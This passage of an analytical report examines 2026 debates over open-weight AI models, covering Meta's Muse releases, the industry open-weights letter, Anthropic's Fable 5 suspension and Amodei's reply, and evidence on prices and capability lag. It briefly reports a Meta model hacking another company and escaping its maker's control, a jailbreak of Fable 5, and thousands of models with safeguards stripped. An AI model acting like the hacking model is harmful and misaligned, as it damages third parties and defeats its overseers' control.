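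Meta kept updating the closed model under the same reasoning. In June, Meta (2026) judged the same safeguards adequate for Contemplating, a mode in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. For Muse Spark 1.1, released on 9 July, Meta (2026) again relied on several layers of safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Zuckerberg promoted that version as part of an effort to offer strong models "at very low cost". Fortune (2026) noted that it still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding test, so its low price was a sensible selling point.

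### Muse Glimmer and the August essay

On 10 August 2026, a few weeks after signing the industry letter in support of open weights, Meta began publishing model weights again. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, about as many as Google's largest Gemma. Meta shrank it from about 55 gigabytes to under 20 to run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported that Meta derived the model from Muse Spark and chose the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence resolved the Open Source Initiative's old complaint about Llama's terms, at least for this model. Meta also promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

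Meta was under clear competitive pressure, as Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 two weeks earlier. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) presented the release as a return to the strategy that had once set Meta apart from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) described it less favourably, as one more restart of a struggling AI programme.

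Zuckerberg explained his reasoning the same day in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want different things, and that safety therefore depends on many people having powerful AI so that they can check one another. As an example, he said that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now.

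Zuckerberg was arguing for wide access, and releasing weights is only one way to provide it. A free app or a cheap API would also give everyone a superintelligent lawyer. He thought the most dangerous course was for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. That is an objection to secret models, but not to closed models that the public can use. He called open source a positive force and wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

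Here is how the essay compares with his 2024 letter:

| Subject | 2024 letter | 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Institutions with more computing power can check small attackers | Kept, and widened to a "balance of power" among people, companies, governments and AI systems |
| Value of being ahead | Rivals are always close, so publishing one model gives up little | Even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" |
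| Meta's income | Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models | Free versions, with extra computing power sold by auction |
| Privacy | Organisations can run the model themselves | Meta will offer a private mode that even it can't see into |
| China | Closing American models won't keep them from China | Keep chip export controls, ease American rules on training data, don't restrict foreign open models |
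| Control of releases | No outside check proposed | Independent directors approve the safety criteria and review each release |

The comparison with Linux is gone, as are the complaint about Apple and the claim that open models would cost half as much to run as closed ones.

The second row shows the most important reversal. Zuckerberg still thought that competitors copied innovations within months, but he now drew the opposite conclusion, that a short lead is very valuable. He was arguing against government reviews that might delay American releases. If a short lead is valuable, Meta also has a strong reason to keep its newest model closed, and within two months it announced one that it meant to keep closed.

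Meta's old claim that selling access was not its business no longer fully holds. Zuckerberg's auction would sell more computing power to users who want more than the free version, at what he promised would be the lowest possible price, and Meta's strongest models are now available through its API. Advertising still funds Meta, although PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, noticed that the essay never mentions it. But Meta now loses a sale when a business downloads its open model instead of paying for its closed one, which rarely happened in the Llama years.

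Zuckerberg also defended distillation, six months after Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using it on Claude. He wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and thought America could not lead in open models if it restricted such learning. The principle is reasonable in general, since every model learns from other people's work, but it doesn't address Anthropic's complaint, which was also about fake accounts and evaded bans. Meta had an obvious interest in this position, since it had used distillation on Muse Spark and would benefit directly from looser rules on training data.

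On cybersecurity, Zuckerberg argued that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has strong tools, and pointed out that Hugging Face had used open models to patch its systems after a recent attack. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. That incident doesn't refute his claim about defenders, but Meta had failed to control its own model, and releasing the model more widely would not have prevented the hack.

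The essay's most practical change is the new role for Meta's board. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He also acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which limits how far its directors can restrain him.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, somewhat later than the "coming weeks" it had promised in August. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion for each token. It needs about half as much storage as Kimi K3, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) explains that it fits in the combined memory of two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes each. Zuckerberg, who had complained about Apple's restrictions about two years earlier, thanked the company.

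Wang called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. That claim rests on Meta's own tests, as Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) cautioned. In those tests, the model scored 76.4 on a coding test where Kimi K3 scored 85, but beat Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools.

Three days earlier, Meta had announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it claimed rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). TechCentral.ie, citing Bloomberg, reported that Wang said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons but wants to continue offering good open alternatives. He expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted their development to stay centred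 in the United States. He also welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open.

By then Meta had less to lose from the release than it would have had in April, because customers who wanted its best model had to get it from Meta. About a dozen cloud and hosting companies offered Muse Spark Open at launch, including Nebius, in which Meta has invested substantially, according to TechCentral.ie. The same article suggests that open release may also ease Meta's duties under the EU's AI Act, which exempts open source models from some paperwork. The exemption helps Glimmer more than Muse Spark Open, because it ends once a model is judged to pose a systemic risk.

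Meta said it had given Muse Spark Open extra safety training because users can modify an open model and run it themselves, Mint reported. Meta also said the model had passed release criteria derived from the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The April report had used the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so Meta had either renamed or replaced the framework. Mint, Arab48 and ETV Bharat all mention safeguards or safety training, but none describes a test like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. They also don't report any explanation from Meta of why the biological risk that kept Muse Spark closed no longer ruled out publishing its successor.

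Extra safety training can't be enough on its own. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss within about two months of its release. Safety training stops casual misuse by people who run the model as published, but the people Meta worried about in April would not run it that way.

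Meta may also have removed more of the dangerous material from the training data for version 1.2. But it had already filtered the data for the original Muse Spark and still rated that model high risk, and similar filtering had made no visible difference to gpt-oss.

Meta's best argument is that other developers had already released capable open models. Kimi K3 had been free to download since July, and Meta's own tests in April suggested that one open model already matched Muse Spark on biological threats. If so, publishing Muse Spark Open would add little danger, but relying on that comparison lets the limit on acceptable danger rise with every stronger open model. Wang's stated practice has a similar weakness because it ties openness to a model's rank among Meta's own models. A model that could help someone make a weapon in April could still do so in October, even if Meta had built a better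 one by then.

Zuckerberg's essay comes closest to explaining the change of mind. He wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it, and that there is little evidence about how likely such attacks are. He wanted governments to focus on controlling dangerous materials and approving treatments faster. This argument is more careful than the one about the superintelligent lawyer because he did not claim that giving everyone the model would by itself stop a pathogen, and the protection would have to come from measures that Meta doesn't control.

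He added that if harmful cases began to appear, "then we should adjust our strategy". Because Muse Spark Open is already public, Meta could apply such an adjustment only to future releases.

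## The July 2026 open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July 2026, about two weeks before it released Muse Glimmer, Meta joined Nvidia, Microsoft and 22 other organisations in an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply in which he also opposed a ban. He differed from the signatories on the narrower question of whether the government should test the most capable models, including open ones, before release.

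### What officials were considering

By then, the idea of acting against Chinese models was about a year old. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Other proposals included a public warning, supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models, and an executive order making American companies that hosted such models liable for security breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who feared regulation would slow innovation blocked all of these plans. Some of those officials then left.

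In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). Six days later two House committees opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*).

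Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with performance close to the American frontier at a much lower price. Within days Kratsios accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model through covert distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such conduct, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot would have had to do any such copying quickly, because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for nearly three weeks in June and the model returned two weeks before K3 came out.

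The New York Times reported that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the report and describes OpenAI and Anthropic pressing for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. The Times relied on unnamed officials and is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its account needs some caution.

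The two companies' public statements were milder. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that it showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI also warned officials about distillation. Anthropic stressed that the developer of an open model can't revoke access to it or update its safeguards. An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source named no company, and "allies" is vague, but the rumour helps explain why other companies thought a ban was a real possibility.

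### The letter's argument

Microsoft organised the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised it in his first post on X. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the original text and the first 25 names. The signatories start with the history of open source software and then make their case under several headings. They do not mention China or Kimi K3.

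The letter argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task, so they can save the most expensive models for the hardest problems. This is sound for routine work, but Google's Gemma would meet most of that need, and the argument does not require anyone to publish a frontier model.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights lower costs by creating competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. This is plausible, at least where the licence allows many hosts to offer the same model.

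The signatories say that having the weights gives a customer control, because it can keep its own data, adapt the model and run it wherever it likes without being locked into one supplier. They say the customer also owns whatever it builds on top. Zuckerberg made much the same case to developers in 2024.

The longest part of the letter is about safety. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

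The claim about closed models is well founded, but it doesn't follow that open ones are safer. A harder problem is that the signatories prefer regulation that ties protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Like NTIA's 2024 plan to wait for evidence, this approach is weak because proof of a danger may arrive only after a model is released, and the signatories concede that release is hard to reverse.

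The signatories ask policymakers not to confuse distillation, a standard technique, with misappropriation. "Unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" call for targeted legal and commercial measures, they write, and sweeping limits on the technique would be a mistake. Kratsios had made nearly the same distinction that week, defending distillation that makes smaller models while condemning large-scale covert copying. Neither he nor the signatories said how they would classify a customer who only breaks a provider's terms of service.

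The signatories also ask the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

### Who signed, and what it commits them to

The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown, had not signed, as Constantin (2026) pointed out that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

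Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists about 270, including Amazon, Intel, AMD and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The total slightly overstates the number of independent signatories, because Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat.

Signing committed OpenAI and Google to very little. The letter's requests all concern what policymakers should do, and no signatory promises to publish anything. The two companies are now on record against "premature" restrictions, which leaves room for later ones, but they would find it awkward to support a general ban in public. OpenAI also signed a defence of distillation while warning officials about it, although the letter's exception for unlawful extraction covers most of what OpenAI had complained of. Both companies endorsed a warning about concentrating advanced AI behind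 a few closed models, a group that includes their own GPT and Gemini.

### The Fable 5 suspension

The letter's warning about dependence had a recent test. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

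The formal cause of the Mythos shutdown was an export control directive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The reason for the directive is less certain, because Anthropic said it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

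RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, relayed reports that the warning came from Amazon, whose account of a jailbreak had made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos 5. These reports concern the stronger model and a more serious flaw, whereas Anthropic described a trivial flaw in Fable 5. The government published nothing about the flaw that would resolve the discrepancy.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and disclose malicious use. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic did not meet these commitments.

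For about nineteen days, a dispute that customers had no part in cut them off from the models they had chosen. An American company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, though it had broken no rule. A company running downloaded weights would have been unaffected. This is good evidence for the letter's claim about control, and governments drew the same lesson. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the British government had begun assessing what losing access to American models would cost the country.

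But the episode is weaker evidence against closed models as a class. The order affected one supplier, and its customers could move to OpenAI, Google or an older Claude, though with some loss of quality and at some expense. The cause was a government decision, and officials have other tools they can use against open models. For example, they could have put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would have left existing copies of K3 working but complicated dealings with the company over its next model.

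The suspension also illustrates what Anthropic values about API access. If the jailbreak had been as serious as the White House seems to have feared, one company could shut the model off for everybody within hours, which Moonshot could not do with K3.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Amodei's statement on 27 July. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He described two fears and argued that a ban would do little about either.

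His main fear is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army. His second fear is that criminals or terrorists use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model behaves dangerously on its own. He thinks open weights may be riskier here, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

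That is a good argument against the measures officials were reported to be discussing. It also goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, since he conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition.

He proposed three measures instead. The first is to stop the sale and smuggling of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He reasons that a model's ability depends heavily on the computing power used to train it, and China can't make enough chips of its own. The second is to act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them. The third is mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed and from any country. Less capable models would be exempt.

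| Question | The signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Ban open weights? | No | No |
| Do they widen access, competition and customer control? | Yes | Yes, though he limits the point on competition to some uses |
| Distillation | Protect the technique; targeted measures against unlawful extraction | The same kind of measures, with a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Chip exports to China | Not mentioned | Stop them |
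| Testing before release | More evaluation, no legal duty | Mandatory above some level of capability |
| Do open weights help people build safeguards? | Yes, because many people can examine them | Not necessarily |
| Does wide access favour defenders? | Yes | Not necessarily, and he doubts it most in biology |

The main dispute about facts is in the last two rows. Amodei thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and that wide access favours attackers. His example was a model that helps someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine takes years to make and distribute. The signatories' examples all come from computer security, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw first. Each side may therefore be right about the danger it has in mind.

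The two sides disagree about safeguards partly because they mean different things by the word. As the letter describes, outside researchers can study an open model closely and invent protections for it. Amodei worries that whoever runs a copy can leave those protections out. He mentioned a possible way around this, research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on training a model in separate modules, and he wanted tests to show whether such methods work.

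### Anthropic's statements since 2023

Amodei's record is mostly consistent, though his emphasis has changed. In July 2023 he told Congress that advanced open source AI was on a "very dangerous path", according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). In January 2026 he set out the same two fears in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In its February post on distillation, Anthropic also warned that open release would spread copied capabilities beyond any government's control. During the Fable dispute in June, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair, transparent legal process based on technical facts.

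In 2023, Amodei stressed that open weights were on a dangerous path, and by July 2026 he wanted to use tests to determine whether they were. None of these statements calls for banning open weights as a category, so the public record doesn't contradict his denial, but it can't show what Anthropic's lobbyists asked for in private. Anthropic declined to comment to the New York Times.

In August Amodei added on X that he favoured "rules of the road" that leave room for open weights while addressing their particular risks. He also argued that open models only partly reduce the concentration of economic power, because training and running them still takes a lot of computing power. This argument applies to K3, which few organisations could run, but much less to Muse Glimmer.

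### The interests on each side

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and later an outside adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. He argues that it tries to keep competitors out by frightening the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In Kahn's account, Sacks predicted that a testing agency, a "DMV for AI", would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which wouldn't adopt the same constraints.

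The argument about cost has some force. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in August. If testing cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be about 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue but 10% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Open models would also cost more to test properly, because testers would have to fine-tune them as an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

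Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. In Massachusetts, according to Axios, Anthropic endorsed a stricter bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

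The exemption doesn't entirely answer Sacks, though. It protects a small developer only until its model becomes good, and a good model from a small company is the kind that takes customers from Anthropic. Amodei wrote that models from start-ups and universities would fall below the line. That is true of most of them now, but not of the ones in this dispute, such as those from the start-up Moonshot.

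Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice between regulation and competition, since San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they face many safety rules. The comparison shows that the two can coexist, but AI regulators might have to judge whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, and restaurant inspectors don't face that kind of question.

The signatories also had commercial interests at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which most people run open models, and its letter calls for more computing power for start-ups but doesn't mention export controls, which would reduce its sales in China. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and many of the smaller signatories rent out those chips. Meta earns its money from advertising and had just begun selling access to its own models. DoorDash, which signed the longer list, was using Chinese models, and the House was investigating it for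 doing so. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

Not every signatory fits that description. Mozilla is not in the chip or cloud business, and its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, criticized Amodei, arguing that a provider can revoke access only for its own customers and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. That goes too far, since the state-backed hackers whom OpenAI cut off before 2024 had accounts, and Anthropic says the laboratories distilling Claude did too. But Krikorian is right that an attacker who loses an account can now switch to a strong open model.

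There is also evidence that worry about frontier AI isn't just a commercial position. On 28 July, the day after Amodei's reply, people working at frontier AI companies published a petition asking the government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

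### Would the testing rule stop open releases?

It would probably stop some, and those would tend to be the most capable. The details matter more than the principle, but Amodei didn't say what result would count as failure, who would decide, or whether testers should consider similar models already in circulation.

If the government tested each model in the form users could obtain, a model with a dangerous capability could pass if offered through an API but fail if offered as a download, as OpenAI's proposal to NTIA had implied in 2024. Muse Spark is a real example, since Meta rated it high risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards and acceptable with them. Under a strict version of Amodei's rule, Meta would have had to show that Muse Spark Open was less dangerous than its predecessor or keep it closed.

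Cybersecurity offers another. In November the chairmen of the two House committees wrote that an American developer had reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in April. If the government applied the same standard to everyone, Zhipu's model would fail. The chairmen don't name the developer, which was presumably a competitor of Zhipu's, but the US standards agency NIST also judged the model the most capable open one yet at cyber tasks. K3 might have done better against that standard, since a joint British and American evaluation in July found it significantly behind other frontier models at cyber tasks.

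Closed models would also fail a strict standard. Anthropic protested in June that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, nobody could release a new frontier model. It admits in its own statement that no provider can yet prevent jailbreaks completely. If regulators accepted imperfect safeguards from API providers but demanded near-perfect ones from open developers, the rule would favour Anthropic's business, whatever the intention.

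The rule would be hardest to apply to the models that prompted it, because an American agency can't stop Moonshot from publishing weights in China. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on passing tests, so the government could forbid companies to host or use a model that failed. But that would ban models one at a time, and Amodei's own objection that bad actors are not legitimate American businesses would still apply. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government to be effective, and thought China might agree because biological weapons threaten it too. Without such an agreement, the rule would mostly stop American open releases, and Chinese developers would supply the models that American companies could no longer publish.

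*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a middle way, a legal safe harbour under which developers would release weights on a schedule after independent risk tests. The paper accepts that the range of models both useful enough to compete and safe enough to publish is narrow.

### What the White House and Congress did next

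The administration took nearly the opposite position to Amodei's. In early June, President Trump signed an order that set up reviews of advanced models before release but did not compel companies to share information, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). On 4 August, officials previewed the resulting framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Companies may submit closed models voluntarily, and the text states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials were considering adding open models later.

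The framework therefore asks to review models that a provider can switch off, but not those that nobody can withdraw. Officials had a practical reason for this, since the review relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, which Moonshot has no reason to seek. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

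The threat of sanctions also faded. China's Ministry of Commerce had responded to it on 27 July by arguing that companies in both countries practise distillation (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, in translation). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA gave Anthropic's accusations official support by issuing a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). But the advisory was only a warning, and by mid-October the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

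The Open-Source AI Leadership Act advanced in Congress around the start of September. According to the Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, the bill would promote American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from adversary countries. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and called this a double standard, but its description of the bill matches the summary in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

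The House inquiry ended with a report on 20 November, after seven months and document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely and that the United States lacks an open alternative at a competitive price and quality. The chairmen compared the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They thought the models would be harder to remove, because companies rename them and build them into other products.

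The lawmakers' twelve recommendations include prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported. They did not ask for a general ban. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, welcomed the first group of recommendations, which is about building an American alternative. He found the report vague about security because it mostly warns of problems that ordinary tests might miss, a risk that buyers of any AI system face. He was more worried that American companies would fail to compete.

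In November officials at the Treasury and the White House science office were also discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three people described the plan to Reuters, whose report ran in Hindustan Times as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, but it was unclear whether it had much support. Airbnb said that it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through American providers. The plan covered companies, but Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using a model from Alibaba, a Chinese company, to help people search proposed regulations.

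## Do open weights lower prices, spread use and speed research? The evidence

The signatories of the July 2026 letter argued that open weights drive innovation. That could mean open weights make AI cheaper, spread its use, let researchers do more with it, or help the best models improve faster. Each claim could be true without the others, and the quality of the evidence varies a lot. All four claims depend partly on how close open models are to the best closed ones.

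### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

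The lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It used a lenient rule, under which an open model had caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model needed a higher score than the older one, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was then five months old. It hadn't caught up with Gemini 3 Pro on the stricter rule, but its margin of error ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could count as level on the lenient one.

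The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so "four months" is probably too low an estimate of how far the open models lag. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

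Other measurements of the lag mostly fall between three and eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It added that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may serve them badly. The lag has also varied a great deal in the past. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

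The lag is also usually longer for companies that avoid Chinese models. On the Interconnects podcast, Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand estimated that the best Chinese open models were four to six months behind and American ones usually eight to nine, though the newest American model was only about six months behind.

Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and translated that lag into the length of task a model can handle. It used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lag puts them ahead by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When the best closed model manages twelve-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours. The difference matters little to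 someone whose tasks take an hour but a lot to someone who wants to delegate a day's work.

A short lag means that a customer who can wait a few months will often be able to download a model about as good as today's closed ones. It doesn't show that openness caused the catching up, because Moonshot and DeepSeek would have trailed by the same number of months if they had kept the same models private. A buyer also can't tell from the lag which jobs an open model can do, a point Lambert (2026) made in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. Mozilla reported that Kimi K3 led a test of building web pages, but that Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead on expert office work, which means judges would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%.

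### Prices

According to Mozilla, the cheapest model of GPT-4's class now costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier, so the price has halved roughly every eight months. Open models improved over the same period, but so did chips and small closed models, and closed developers were competing with each other, so we can't tell from prices alone how much each of these contributed.

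Vercel, a cloud company, runs an AI Gateway through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reported that customers used 59% more tokens in July than in June but spent only 37% more. Vercel calculated that the average price per token would barely have changed if customers had kept June's mix of models. The fall in average price therefore came mostly from customers moving work to cheaper models rather than from sellers cutting prices. Three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix.

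Open models were an important part of that cheaper supply but not all of it. OpenAI's average price also dropped sharply, because most of its new traffic went to GPT-5-Nano, a small closed model. Anthropic, at the expensive end, didn't have to respond. The average price of its tokens rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times everyone else's, and it received 65% of the spending with 30% of the tokens. Vercel concluded that price competition was happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it".

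Since then the pressure seems to have reached expensive models too. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* cited Vercel's November data showing that Anthropic's share of spending had halved since December, to about 32%. Infostart, relaying the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagships in the same week as part of a price war with Chinese rivals. This fits the claim that open weights force closed developers to compete. But OpenAI's share rose from about 9% to 15% over the same period, so Anthropic also lost share to a closed rival.

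Prices of open models can also rise. DeepSeek's August price increase, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price, made output tokens 2.3 to 4.6 times more expensive. Competition from other hosts limits how far an open developer can raise its prices, though DeepSeek's low costs allow it some increase.

To show that open releases cause price cuts, a study would have to compare price changes for closed models that suddenly face a strong open rival with those for closed models that don't. The results would still be hard to interpret, because companies often change prices when they launch new models of their own.

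### Use, and why the figures disagree

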